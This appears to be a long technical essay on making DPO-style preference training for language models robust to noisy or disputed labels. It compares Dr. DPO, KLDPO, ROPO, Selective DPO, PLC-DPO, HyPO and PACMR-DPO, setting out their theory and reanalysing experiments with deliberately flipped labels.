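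Random flips lead to a similar condition. If everyone prefers the same answer and a share ε of labels flip, the clean distribution is a reweighting of the noisy one at a distance of −log(1 − ε). At β′ = 1, the clean loss is below the Dr. DPO loss exactly when the model gives the right answer a probability above one half, whatever ε is. So the bound applies only to prompts the model already ranks correctly.

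The same optimism is harmless when the purpose is to find a lower limit. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a confidence interval for the lowest loss any model can achieve. Solving the worst-case problem gives the upper end of the interval, and solving the best-case problem gives the lower end. *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample* (2021) lists such intervals among the established uses of best-case optimization.

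An optimistic method can have a valid guarantee against contaminated data, but the guarantee takes a different form. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) bounds the gap between the tilted loss on contaminated training data and the average loss on clean data when the tilt is negative. The bound includes one term for how much tilting lowers the loss and another that grows with the size of the contamination. The ordinary average of an unbounded loss like DPO's has no comparable bound, because a tiny share of bad examples can raise it by any amount.

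The bound is too loose to be much use to a developer. Suppose the root-mean-square loss is at most 1 on both clean and noisy labels, the true preferences are unanimous and 20% of labels are flipped. Even with unlimited data, the bound is about 2.1 at t = −1 and no lower than 1.8 at any tilt, while a model that guesses has a loss of 0.69. Tilting worked better in practice than the bound guarantees. Aminian and colleagues tested it on a small classification problem, adding outliers from a normal distribution equal to 35% of the training set. Ordinary training had a loss of 0.30 on clean data. The best negative tilt reduced it to 0.16, and a tilt chosen by minimizing the bound reduced it to 0.20.

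### Before training or after

Dr. DPO isn't robust in the DRO sense, but the word has an older meaning. Robust statistics, a field that took shape in the 1960s, is about estimating something from data that may contain errors. The readings 9, 10, 10, 11 and 100 have a median of 10 but a mean of 28, because one bad reading can move a mean by any amount. A statistician who uses the median reduces the influence of extreme readings, believing they are more likely to be mistakes.

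Blanchet and colleagues explain the difference from DRO by the order of moves in a game between a statistician and nature. In DRO, the statistician chooses a model using clean data, and nature then changes the environment in the way that hurts that model most, so the statistician has to prepare for the worst case. In robust statistics, nature corrupts the data first, the statistician sees the result, and the model then faces the original, uncorrupted environment. The statistician can therefore try to undo the corruption. The set of nearby distributions now represents what the data might have been before the corruption, and Blanchet and colleagues call it a rectification set. Choosing the distribution in this set that the model fits best gives the same min-min problem as Dr. DPO.

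The two weightings address different worries about preference data. Weighting D up fits a preference shift, which happens after training, when the model's users differ from its annotators. Weighting D down fits labeling errors, which happen before training and don't change what users want.

But the order of moves doesn't by itself show that optimism is correct. In the earlier survey, 68% of the forms are marked yes. Suppose we know only that the error rate is between zero and 20%, so the true share of yes answers is between 68% and 80%. An optimist picks the value in that range that a model could fit best, which is 80%. A pessimist picks the model with the lowest worst-case loss over the range, which predicts 68%. Both are trying to undo errors that happened before training. The pessimist's loss is about 0.04 higher than necessary if the error rate is 20%, and the optimist's is higher by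 about the same amount if it is zero. Knowing when the errors happened tells us what the set of distributions represents, but we still need evidence about which distribution is the true one.

### Is the optimistic formula robust at all?

Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, state this objection more sharply. They call the optimistic formula "antithetical to a robust formulation". They think its supporters should derive its protection from first principles, instead of justifying it indirectly by showing that it reproduces well-known robust procedures.

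*Distributionally Favorable Optimization* (Jiang and Xie, 2021) develops best-case optimization into a general framework. Jiang and Xie argue that DRO on its own gives too much emphasis to endogenous outliers, their term for scenarios whose loss becomes very large or even infinite under some decisions. A decision-maker may then focus entirely on a case that should have been set aside. KLDPO at a temperature of 0.005 illustrates this danger, because a single pair can dominate a whole batch. Jiang and Xie also combine the two approaches, using favorable optimization to handle the outliers and DRO to protect performance on new data. They propose a criterion, decision outlier robustness, for choosing among favorable formulations.

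Their framework recovers the median, among other procedures. Let dᵢ be the distance of reading i from an estimate, and let ωᵢ be that reading's weight. We choose the weights to minimize Σ ωᵢdᵢ², subject to Σ 1/ωᵢ = n². The solution makes ωᵢ proportional to 1/dᵢ, so readings far from the estimate count for less, and the minimum is (Σ dᵢ)²/n². The best estimate is therefore the one with the smallest total distance to the readings, which is the median. The result is elegant, but it also shows what Chan and colleagues mean. The condition on the weights seems to have little motivation other than producing the median, and we trust the outcome because we already trust the median.

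Chan and colleagues trace the conflict between the two fields to missing assumptions. If the true distribution could be anything, an extreme reading might be genuine, and no method can tell it from an error. Worst-case optimization has to allow for that possibility, so it emphasizes the examples with the largest losses. If we assume instead that clean data follow, for example, a normal distribution with an unknown mean, a reading of 100 among readings near 10 is probably an error. We can then suppress outliers while staying pessimistic, by considering only the distributions that fit the assumption. Chan and colleagues prove that for a family of bell-like distributions, this approach yields a confidence set no larger than the one from a classical robust estimator by Peter Huber.

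Optimism can be justified from first principles in some cases. Blanchet and colleagues report that the min-min formula can estimate a mean from contaminated data about as accurately as any method could. The result assumes that the uncontaminated data have thin tails, and it restricts the rectification set to "resilient" distributions, whose mean barely changes when a small part of the distribution is removed. Without such a restriction, an optimistic method could treat any data that didn't fit as contamination.

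Dr. DPO's set contains every reweighting of the pairs within the radius, with no such restriction, so any protection has to come from assumptions about the labels. For β′ = 1, the assumptions under which σ(−m) tolerates random label flips are enough. This answers Chan and colleagues' objection for that setting, since the argument doesn't rely on older procedures. The argument doesn't extend to lower values of β′, where training can converge to the wrong answer.

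### What each method may claim

For the 75–25 example, the table shows each model's average loss if the labels are honest and users resemble the annotators, if the labels are honest but the shares reverse among users, and if the 25% are errors and everyone wants the majority's answer.

| Method | Probability of the majority's answer | Users like the annotators | Shares reverse | The 25% are errors |
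|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Plain DPO | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1.11 | 0.29 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 1.75 | 0.11 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 1 | no limit | no limit | 0 |

We can say that KLDPO limits the loss when the mix of recorded preferences changes by no more than a set amount, but not that it resists labeling errors.

Wu and colleagues' tests with deliberately flipped labels support the claim that Dr. DPO resists random labeling errors, so it can fairly be called "robust" in the older statistical sense. But this is not worst-case robustness, and neither the name nor the DRO derivation is a reason to expect good results under a preference shift. In the example, Dr. DPO does much worse than plain DPO when the shares reverse.

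Dr. DPO is also a poor choice when the 25% are an honest minority and the users are the same people as the annotators. No one corrupted the data before training, and nothing changes afterwards, so neither version of Blanchet and colleagues' game applies. Plain DPO has the lowest loss here because it reproduces the actual split, whereas Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 would correct the minority's labels as if they were mistakes.

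## Are badly fitted pairs mislabeled or hard?

KLDPO raises pair D's weight and Dr. DPO lowers it. Which is better depends largely on how many of the worst-fitted pairs have flipped labels. In ordinary preference data, probably fewer than half do. Flipped labels are more common among these pairs than elsewhere and may even be a majority at the extreme. But many badly fitted pairs have correct labels that the model can't yet learn from, and others are close to ties.

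### Does a high loss reveal a flip?

ROPO drops the pairs with the highest loss, so it works best if most of those pairs are flipped. In the earlier example from Liang and colleagues, with 30% of labels flipped and 60% support for the better answer, DPO's loss is guaranteed to separate flipped from unflipped labels only within 4 percentage points of the optimum.

The tolerance is small because even the best-fitting DPO model barely separates flipped labels from correct ones. It gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.54, so a correct label has p = 0.54 and a flipped one has p = 0.46. If each can be off by 4 points, both can be at 0.50.

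Even an untrained model, which gives every label p = 0.5, is only 4 points from both values. The main obstacle is that the averages for the two kinds of label never differ by more than 8 points, so ordinary variation between pairs can easily hide the difference.

The tolerance is 50 points for σ(−m), the bounded term in ROPO's loss, because at the optimum p = 1 for the majority's labels and p = 0 for all others. With the full ROPO loss at α = 14, p settles at 0.75 and 0.25 for the two kinds of label in the example.

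However, even perfect separation would not isolate the flipped labels. On a prompt with a 60–40 split and 30% flips, 46% of the recorded labels go against the majority. Of those 46 percentage points, 18 are flipped majority votes and 28 are correctly recorded minority votes. If a filter removed every label opposing the majority, 39% of the removed labels would be flipped, compared with 30% in the whole dataset.

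Liang and colleagues also tested how well loss separates mislabeled pairs from the rest, using Llama-2-7B trained on Reddit summaries with some labels deliberately flipped. Flipped pairs made up about 34% of the highest-loss fifth under DPO and 60% under ROPO. Both losses fall as p rises, so for any one model they rank pairs in the same order. The gap therefore comes from training with different losses, and using ROPO's formula only to filter the DPO-trained model's pairs would select the same ones.

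Interpreting both percentages requires knowing what share of labels was flipped, which the paper doesn't report for this test. Its other tests flip 20% or 40% of labels. If the rate was 40%, DPO's highest-loss fifth would contain fewer flipped labels than a random sample of the same size, so DPO would have fitted flipped labels better than correct ones. That is hard to believe, so 20% is more likely. At that rate, DPO's highest-loss fifth would contain 1.7 times as many flipped labels as a random sample, and ROPO's would contain three times as many. DPO's loss would therefore help identify flipped labels, but two thirds of the pairs in its highest-loss fifth would still have their original labels.

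Under DPO, the gap between flipped and correct labels also narrowed from the first epoch to the second. One likely reason is that the model memorized the flipped labels. Another is that Liang and colleagues used the first-epoch model as the reference for the second epoch, which reset every margin to zero.

### Dropping the hardest pairs

Memorization matters less if the model hasn't trained on the pair. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split a dataset into random halves, train a model on each half with plain DPO, and measure its loss on the other half. They do this three times and average each pair's loss over the three models that weren't trained on it. Their method, Selective DPO, then trains only on the pairs with the lowest average loss, in order from lowest to highest.

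They first checked whether difficulty is a stable property of a pair. For 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback, they recorded the training step after which the margin stayed above 0.4. Across 40 runs (four models, each trained on ten subsets), the models learned the pairs in much the same order. A pair's average step also correlated with its average held-out loss, at about 0.93.

This shows that high losses are not just accidents of a particular run, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct. The test pairs had the same labels in every run, so a pair with a flipped label would contradict what the model learned each time, and the model would learn it late, or never, in all 40 runs.

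Gao and colleagues then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with and without the difficult pairs. All four did better without them, on both UltraFeedback and Argilla-7k, a smaller, cleaner dataset. On UltraFeedback, including the harder half lowered the win rate by an average of 9.4%. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult ones. The difficult pairs did more harm on UltraFeedback, which other researchers had found to contain mislabeled pairs, so wrong labels probably explain some of the harm.

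The benchmark results on UltraFeedback show large gains. The "corrected labels" rows are DPO runs in which the team flipped the labels that the reward model ArmoRM identified as suspect.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 12.5 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO with corrected labels | 13.1 | 15.4 | 10.9 |
| Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | 28.9 | 27.1 | 17.0 |
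| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 15.5 | 18.2 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO with corrected labels | 15.9 | 19.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO | 25.3 | 24.9 | 24.1 |

Some of this gain may have other causes. The plain DPO scores come from another team's paper, while Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for Selective DPO themselves. They also acknowledge that their method favors longer responses. The comparisons across four models are more reliable, because Gao's team tuned the learning rate for plain DPO and reused it for the selected data.

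Dropping half the data also lowered math scores. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Mistral-7B scored 41% before preference training, 30% after DPO and 14% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues say this happened because the hard pairs included much of the math and because the model often put correct answers in the wrong format. When they kept 60% of the pairs instead of 50%, the score rose to 29%. The model apparently learned something useful from the extra 10% of pairs, which would be surprising if most of them were mislabeled.

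### What reversing the labels can show

To test whether wrong labels caused the damage, Gao and colleagues sorted Argilla-7k by held-out loss and reversed the labels on the hardest 40%. Mistral-7B's performance still fell when training reached those pairs, so the team concluded that label noise is not the primary cause.

The test supports a weaker conclusion. If a share f of the labels in that group is wrong, reversing all of them leaves a share 1 − f wrong. Reversal can only improve the labels when f is above one half:

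| Wrong labels in the hardest 40% | Wrong after reversal | Wrong labels in the whole dataset, if all are in that group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 4% |
| 25% | 75% | 10% |
| 37.5% | 62.5% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 75% | 25% | 30% |

So even if every wrong label in Argilla-7k was among the hardest 40% of pairs, reversing those pairs could have helped only if more than 20% of the dataset was mislabeled. Gao and colleagues chose Argilla-7k partly for its quality, so its error rate was probably below 20%. The result shows that most of the hardest pairs are not mislabeled, but it would have been the same if a third of them were.

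The corrected-label runs are better evidence, because they changed only the labels that ArmoRM disputed. These runs gained less than one point on every measure in the table, whereas Selective DPO gained between 7 and 16. If ArmoRM found most of the errors, then errors explain little of the harm that the difficult pairs do. ArmoRM's scores also varied little with difficulty. The difficult pairs had somewhat more negative score gaps between labeled winner and loser, but the ranges overlapped heavily with those of easier pairs. A group made up mostly of flips should have stood out. (A reward model can share the blind spots of the model in training, so neither result is conclusive.)

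Gao and colleagues also examined individual pairs at different levels of loss. Around the 60th percentile, where performance began to fall, their three examples had correct labels but required long addition, logical inference or translation from Japanese to Filipino. They describe the pairs with the highest losses as likely mislabeled. In one of these, the task is to punctuate a line about a ferry trip. The labeled loser provides only the punctuated line, while the labeled winner adds a paragraph about the coast of Alaska. Three examples per level are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that flipped labels become more common as the loss rises, which a method that treats the hardest 40% of pairs as one group would not account for.

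### Larger models can use more of the data

A larger model can learn some pairs that are too hard for a smaller one, but its size doesn't make a flipped label correct. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on increasing shares of Argilla-7k, adding pairs from easy to hard, and estimated the share at which each model performed best. That share was 64% for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B and 81% for the 14B.

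This is the best evidence that many badly fitted pairs are hard rather than flipped. Roughly 17% of the dataset hurt the smallest model but helped the largest, and a group of mostly wrong labels is unlikely to help any model. The exact percentages are uncertain, because each is the peak of a curve fitted to scattered scores and ArmoRM alone judged the answers. Larger models may also tolerate a few wrong labels better, which would move the peak in the same direction as hard pairs would.

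A related test ordered the data for a 7B model by the 3B model's ranking. This helped somewhat, but less than using the 7B model's own ranking. Part of a pair's difficulty is therefore shared across models, and flipped labels would contribute to that part. The rest depends on the model's ability. Even the 14B model did best when the hardest 19% of pairs were left out. Those pairs could be any mixture of flipped labels, near-ties and pairs that were still too difficult for the model.

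So whether to drop a pair depends on the model as well as the label. A filter set to remove 40% of the data for a 3B model would discard good pairs if it were used for a larger model.

### Sorting pairs by cause

If badly fitted pairs have different causes, it would help to treat each cause differently. *PLC-DPO* tries to do this by giving each pair three scores, one for a clean label, one for a flipped label and one for a tie. It first expresses the margin relative to other recent pairs:

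z = (m − running average of m) / (running standard deviation of m)

The clean score rises with z, the flipped score falls with z, and the tie score falls as z moves away from zero. A softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The training loss is the weighted sum of the DPO loss on the recorded label, the DPO loss on the reversed label, and a tie loss that pulls the margin toward zero.

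Suppose the average and standard deviation come from the four example pairs, all three states start with equal odds, and both of the method's temperature settings are 1. The result is:

| Pair | Margin | Clean | Flipped | Tie | DPO weight | Weight in the sorted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 89% | 6% | 6% | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| B | 0 | 47% | 27% | 27% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| C | −1 | 27% | 47% | 27% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
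| D | −3 | 6% | 89% | 6% | 0.95 | 0.06 |

Although the method treats D as 89% flipped, training still pushes slightly toward D's recorded label, because the model already ranks the pair the opposite way and the reversed label therefore has little effect. So PLC-DPO mostly reduces D's influence, as ROPO does, rather than teaching the opposite preference. The full method blends this sorted loss with ordinary DPO and relies more on the sorted loss when one of the three states clearly dominates, so D's final weight lies between 0.06 and 0.95.

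The example also shows a weakness in how the method finds ties. The model favors neither response in B, yet B looks clean because its margin is above average. In a batch with an average margin of +2, a pair at +1 would look more likely to be flipped than clean unless the starting odds favored clean labels.

The PLC-DPO team tested the sorting by flipping 20% of labels. The average flipped weight was 0.473 on the flipped pairs and 0.197 on the rest. Given one pair of each kind, the method gave the flipped one the higher weight about 73% of the time. But there were four times as many unflipped pairs, so they received about 62% of the total flipped weight. Some of those pairs were surely mislabeled to begin with, though probably not most.

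Artificial ties were harder to recognize. When the team replaced 30% of the pairs with exact ties, a model trained on the original data gave the tied pairs an average tie weight of 0.094, against 0.084 for ordinary pairs. The flipped weight distinguished them slightly better, at 0.194 for tied pairs against 0.127 for ordinary ones. Even so, a model trained with PLC-DPO on the data with added ties beat DPO in 68.5% of comparisons, up from 58.3% without them. PLC-DPO may help by reducing the influence of doubtful pairs, even when it misidentifies why they are doubtful.

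Removing the flipped state lowered the average win rate of a small model from 59% to 52%, while removing the tie state lowered it only to 58%. This fits the example, where most of the cancellation of D's push comes from the flipped state.

Sorting pairs by the model's own margin could also reinforce the model's mistakes. To test this, the team extended the initial period of plain DPO from 7% to 30% of training, and the method detected flips about as well as before. They also compared its flipped weights on 8,000 unaltered pairs with the rankings of an independent reward model, which ranked the two responses opposite to the label in 22.9% of pairs. The method gave one of these pairs a higher flipped weight than one of the other pairs about 78% of the time. These checks make it unlikely that chance events early in training determine the sorting, but they don't rule out a bias that both models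 share, such as favoring long answers.

Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO beat DPO in 60.5% of comparisons on average. On two fairly clean datasets, Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, it only matched DPO. In the same tests, ROPO won 59.6% of comparisons on UltraFeedback but only 34.6% on Nectar-60k. We would expect this drop if ROPO suppressed or discarded many correct pairs, but its practice of labeling the model's own responses as losers could also have caused it.

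*CompassDPO* (2026) also uses the DPO margin to control training. Jilong Liu and colleagues first released it in March as wDPO, for "winsorized" DPO. Winsorizing replaces extreme values with less extreme ones instead of discarding them. In the revised version, they argue that earlier robust methods overlook how unreliable comparisons distort the update from a whole batch. Their method regulates training without an external reward model and could stop one pair from dominating a batch, as can happen in KLDPO.

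### Pairs the reference model ranks wrongly

A low DPO loss doesn't always mean that the model prefers the labeled winner. The margin measures change from the reference model, so a pair can look well fitted when the model is still wrong. Let d be log π(winner|x) − log π(loser|x), and let d₀ be the same quantity for the reference model. Then

m = β(d − d₀)

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, give an example with β = 1, d₀ = −3 and d = −1. The margin is +2 and the weight is 0.12, the same as for pair A, but the model still assigns the loser 2.7 times the probability of the winner. They call this "premature satisfaction" because DPO reduces the pair's weight before the model has learned the right order.

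A pair can also have a high loss when the model ranks it correctly. For example, a pair with d₀ = 5 and d = 2 has the same margin as pair D, but the model still favors the labeled winner. High-loss pairs are therefore those on which training has moved the model away from the label, whether or not the model ranks them wrongly.

As a remedy, Yuan and colleagues propose HyPO, which replaces d₀ with zero whenever d₀ is negative. In their example, the weight rises from 0.12 to 0.73. At the start of training, when d is also −3, the weight rises from 0.50 to 0.95. HyPO gives extra weight to pairs for which the reference model ranks the rejected response above the chosen one, and leaves the other pairs' weights unchanged. It improved on DPO by an average of 41.2% in relative terms on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

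Premature satisfaction may also explain the finding behind FocalPO, that DPO rarely corrects pairs the model ranked wrongly before training. Those pairs may be learnable, but DPO may reduce their weight too soon. How much this matters depends on β. With β = 0.01, the pair in the example would have a margin of only 0.02 and a weight of 0.495, just below the initial weight of 0.5.

Yuan and colleagues found that even a reference model already trained on preferences had a negative d₀ on about 45% of UltraFeedback's training pairs. The probability of a whole response usually falls with every added token, so d₀ will often be negative just because the winner is longer. The 45% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many pairs are mislabeled, or even of how many the reference model misjudges.

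RAPPO, the filtering method in *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, does the opposite and drops the hardest pairs. Zhu and colleagues report 34.8% higher helpfulness than DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers. In another comparison, they found that RAPPO cut toxic responses from 6.3% to between 2.3% and 2.6%.

HyPO pushes harder on these pairs, which should help the model learn them if the labels are correct but makes the damage worse if the labels are flipped. RAPPO drops the pairs, which is right if the labels are flipped but throws away useful information if they are correct. Both methods beat DPO on their own benchmarks, so we can't tell from a better score alone whether the disputed labels were correct, but we could by checking them independently.

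### Do annotators disagree by mistake?

The PLC-DPO team looked for signs of human disagreement in MultiPref, where four annotators judged each comparison. They divided the dataset by how much the annotators agreed and measured the average tie weight:

| Annotators' judgments | Comparisons | Average tie weight |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 4,413 | 0.081 |
| Divided | 4,774 | 0.090 |
| Mostly ties | 1,274 | 0.100 |

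The weights rise in the expected order, and with this many comparisons the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the differences are tiny, and a tie weight of 0.09 is almost no help in telling whether people disagreed on a particular pair. The "unanimous" category also seems to be loose, since Jha's figures for the same dataset imply that all four annotators gave the same answer on only about 2,200 comparisons.

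The table can't show why people disagreed. A better way to separate mistakes from opinions is to have people judge the same pair again. Someone who misread a response will probably choose differently the second time, while someone who prefers blunt answers should keep choosing them. The inconsistent scores in PRISM suggest unstable judgment more than firm opinion, and the near-ties in Meta's Llama 2 data fit that explanation.

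*RE-PO* counts varying expertise as one source of label noise, which is reasonable for math problems, where an answer is right or wrong. But when an expert and a crowdworker disagree about tone, the expert's preference is no more the true label than the crowdworker's. The same pattern of disagreement can therefore reflect error on one prompt and a real difference in preference on another.

Most disagreement in general-purpose datasets probably comes from near-ties and unstable judgments rather than plain mistakes or firm differences of opinion. A near-tie justifies neither a large push toward the recorded label nor a confident reversal. Averages could still hide a small group with consistent views. If a dataset records who made each judgment, developers can look for such a group by checking whether people who dissent on one prompt dissent in the same direction on similar ones, a pattern that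 random mistakes would not produce.

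## What tests with deliberately flipped labels show

In ordinary preference data, nobody knows for certain which disputed labels are wrong. Researchers can get around this by flipping a known share of the training labels, training a model with each method, and testing it on labels they did not flip.

### Accuracy falls, but win rates can rise

Wu and colleagues reversed up to 40% of the training labels in HH-RLHF and trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, for one epoch with each method. They measured accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model's margin favors the labeled winner. They also measured win rate, the share of prompts on which GPT-4 chose the model's answer over the dataset's preferred one.

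| Method | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 20% flipped | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.63 | 61.28 | 55.23 | 54.36 | 49.00 |
| cDPO | 63.48 | 61.48 | 55.31 | 51.46 | 45.68 |
| rDPO | 64.37 | 62.53 | 57.11 | 52.15 | 53.54 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.22 | 64.19 | 58.83 | 56.67 | 61.65 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. With 40% of labels flipped, Dr. DPO keeps 54% of its original advantage over guessing, rDPO keeps 49% and DPO keeps 38%. Dr. DPO led DPO by 2.6 points with no added flips and by 3.6 points with 40% flipped, so most of its lead has little to do with the added flips. rDPO's lead over DPO grew by a similar amount, from 0.7 points to 1.9.

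Oddly, Dr. DPO's win rate is 5 points higher with 40% of labels flipped than with none. Random flips carry no information about what people want, and the same model got worse at ranking pairs, so the rise must be a side effect or luck.

Some of the rise in Dr. DPO's win rate may be luck. In a second evaluation, at a temperature of 0.7 (a setting that controls how random the output is), its win rate rose by only 3 points with flipped labels, from 53.6 to 56.7. DPO's stayed near 48, although the flips had lowered it by 5 points in the first evaluation. On unaltered data, switching to the second evaluation lowered DPO's win rate by 6 points, more than the rise we are trying to explain.

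Flips also slow training, because they shrink the average push toward the true winner. On film reviews, Wu and colleagues saw DPO move away from the reference model more slowly as they flipped more labels. Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 pushes the model toward certainty, so on unaltered data the model may overshoot and write worse answers while ranking pairs better. One could test this by stopping the unflipped run at the distance from the reference model that the flipped run reached, and comparing win rates there.

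The judge may also affect the results. In one published example, GPT-4 preferred Dr. DPO's answer about Christmas decorations because it was a detailed guide, even though one of its steps, cutting circles out of pinecones "for heads and arms", makes little sense.

Some of the evidence for Dr. DPO is stronger. With 40% of labels flipped, its win rate was 12.65 points higher than DPO's, and its KL divergence from the reference model was lower (7.96 versus 8.32), so the higher win rate doesn't come from moving further from that model. On film reviews, lowering β did not restore DPO to its performance without flipped labels, which makes it less likely that a poorly chosen β explains why DPO does worse with them.

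### ROPO's comparison

Liang and colleagues used two 7B models and three datasets: UltraFeedback, Alpaca Comparison (52,000 instructions with answers that GPT-4 scored) and Reddit summaries. GPT-4 judged the results, and ties counted as half a win. The baselines included IPO, a variant of DPO that pulls the margin toward a fixed target. Each cell gives the win rate with no added flips, then with 40% of labels flipped.

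| Dataset and model | DPO | IPO | rDPO | cDPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Mistral | 90.60 → 82.67 | 88.45 → 82.86 | 86.96 → 83.23 | 76.27 → 58.88 | 91.06 → 87.70 |
| Alpaca, Mistral | 69.81 → 65.84 | 68.70 → 61.74 | 68.45 → 66.34 | 65.09 → 62.11 | 75.40 → 74.04 |
| Reddit, Mistral | 63.00 → 49.60 | 62.00 → 45.20 | 62.40 → 52.60 | 59.40 → 49.40 | 79.00 → 75.80 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-2 | 60.50 → 54.04 | 59.75 → 50.06 | 57.76 → 55.90 | 54.04 → 54.16 | 68.94 → 66.71 |
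| Alpaca, Llama-2 | 51.06 → 44.72 | 51.80 → 49.57 | 49.81 → 49.94 | 52.17 → 48.20 | 55.90 → 54.53 |
| Reddit, Llama-2 | 56.80 → 35.20 | 54.20 → 51.60 | 54.80 → 46.00 | 52.20 → 43.00 | 78.80 → 79.20 |

ROPO does best in every comparison, including those with 20% of labels flipped. rDPO's results depend on the flip rate. It does worse than DPO in all six comparisons with no added flips, better in three of six at 20%, and better in all six at 40%. Its theory predicts this pattern, because the correction slightly hurts performance when there is little to correct. Liang and colleagues chose ε separately for each dataset and flip rate, from values between 0.1 and 0.4, an advantage most developers would not have.

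cDPO's fall to 58.88 is harder to explain. The paper prints the cDPO loss with ε and 1 − ε swapped, which would train the model toward the labeled loser. But if the code had the same mistake, flipping labels should have brought cDPO closer to the true preferences, and on UltraFeedback with Mistral its score fell at each step. The swap is probably a misprint. In that case, the collapse has no obvious cause, because on such noisy labels cDPO should leave a model near where it started.

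### Hidden errors in the unaltered data?

Both teams take their method's lead on unaltered data as a sign that some of the labels were already wrong. This explanation is plausible for HH-RLHF, where audits have found errors. It also fits the PLC-DPO tests, in which ROPO performed worse than DPO on a fairly clean dataset.

However, if the hidden errors were random flips, rDPO should benefit too, but it lost to DPO in all six of Liang and colleagues' unaltered settings. Hidden errors also make the size of Dr. DPO's lead hard to explain. If 15% of HH-RLHF's labels were already wrong, flipping a random 20% would nearly double the error rate, to 29%, yet the flips raised Dr. DPO's accuracy lead over DPO only from 2.6 points to 2.9.

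Wu and colleagues also tested Dr. DPO and DPO on Reddit summaries, apparently without added flips. At a temperature of 0.5, Dr. DPO won 71% of its comparisons and DPO won 47%. In Liang and colleagues' tests, flipping 40% of the Reddit labels lowered DPO's results by 13 and 22 points, so a smaller number of natural errors is unlikely to account for the full 24-point gap.

Another explanation is that these methods help by giving less weight to hard pairs. In the Selective DPO experiments, leaving out difficult pairs helped much more than correcting suspect labels, so a method that gives badly fitted pairs less weight could beat DPO even if every label were right. ROPO's small lead on unaltered UltraFeedback with Mistral appeared only with resampling, so it has a separate cause. Hidden errors probably explain some of the lead on HH-RLHF, but I don't expect them to explain most of the lead on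 other datasets. Training on pairs labeled without error by a fixed scoring rule would settle whether these methods can beat DPO when no labels are wrong.

### A learned weight

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) replaces the fixed weighting rule with a learned one. Its method, PACMR-DPO, multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight between 0 and 1. A small network computes this weight from the margin, which is the difference between two terms, and from the sum of those terms.

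To train the network without clean labels, the team translates prompts into Chinese and back, then adjusts the weights so that the model's confident preferences stay the same on the reworded prompts. This method can't detect a bias that rewording doesn't change, such as a preference for long answers.

The team trained Llama-2-7B for one epoch, and GPT-5.1 compared each method's answers with plain DPO's on 800 prompts. The paper's own win rates give no credit for ties. Counting ties as half a win, as Liang and colleagues do, gives these win rates against DPO:

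| Method | Reddit, 20% | Reddit, 30% | Reddit, 40% | HH-RLHF, 20% | HH-RLHF, 30% | HH-RLHF, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 39.1 | 37.8 | 42.6 | 39.6 | 39.6 | 45.4 |
| IPO | 29.3 | 35.8 | 43.4 | 33.2 | 38.4 | 44.3 |
| rDPO | 66.4 | 70.7 | 70.6 | 62.6 | 66.3 | 61.1 |
| Dr. DPO | 72.2 | 75.9 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 72.0 | 61.8 |
| PACMR-DPO | 73.8 | 76.3 | 74.8 | 72.4 | 80.4 | 62.0 |

One of the paper's controls helps us judge how seriously to take these win rates. It uses a fixed weight equal to p, which makes the gradient weight p(1 − p). Apart from scaling within each batch, this is Dr. DPO's rule at its default of β′ = 1. If Qu and colleagues ran Dr. DPO at that default, the two methods are nearly identical, yet their win rates differ by up to 2.7 points. PACMR-DPO beats Dr. DPO by more than 2.7 points in only two of the six columns.

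PACMR-DPO's learned weights show how well it finds flipped pairs. With 20% of the Reddit labels flipped, flipped pairs had an average weight of 0.33 and the others 0.72, which cut the flipped pairs' share of the total weight from 20% to 10%. On HH-RLHF with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.498 and 0.519, and the share fell only from 40% to 39%. PACMR-DPO still won 62% of comparisons with DPO in that test, so its advantage there must come mostly from something other than finding flipped pairs.

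rDPO catches up with Dr. DPO at 40%, passing it on Reddit and coming within a point on HH-RLHF. A likely reason is that Dr. DPO relies on the model's opinion of each label, which is least reliable when many labels are wrong, and rDPO ignores that opinion. Even a version of the weighting network trained on clean labels reached only 61.4% on HH-RLHF at 40%.

### Weights for single tokens

*PORT* weights individual tokens. At each position, it compares how probable the model finds the loser's token and the winner's token, each expressed as a percentile F among all tokens in the batch. The weight is

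1.5 · exp(−0.3 · (F of loser's token − F of winner's token))

so a position counts for less when the loser's token ranks higher. The comparison is crude, because the tenth token of one answer may have nothing to do with the tenth token of the other. The weights also stay between 1.1 and 2.0, and they multiply terms inside the margin. An average weight of 1.5 therefore acts much like raising β by half, and a DPO run with that higher β would show how much of PORT's gain comes from this.

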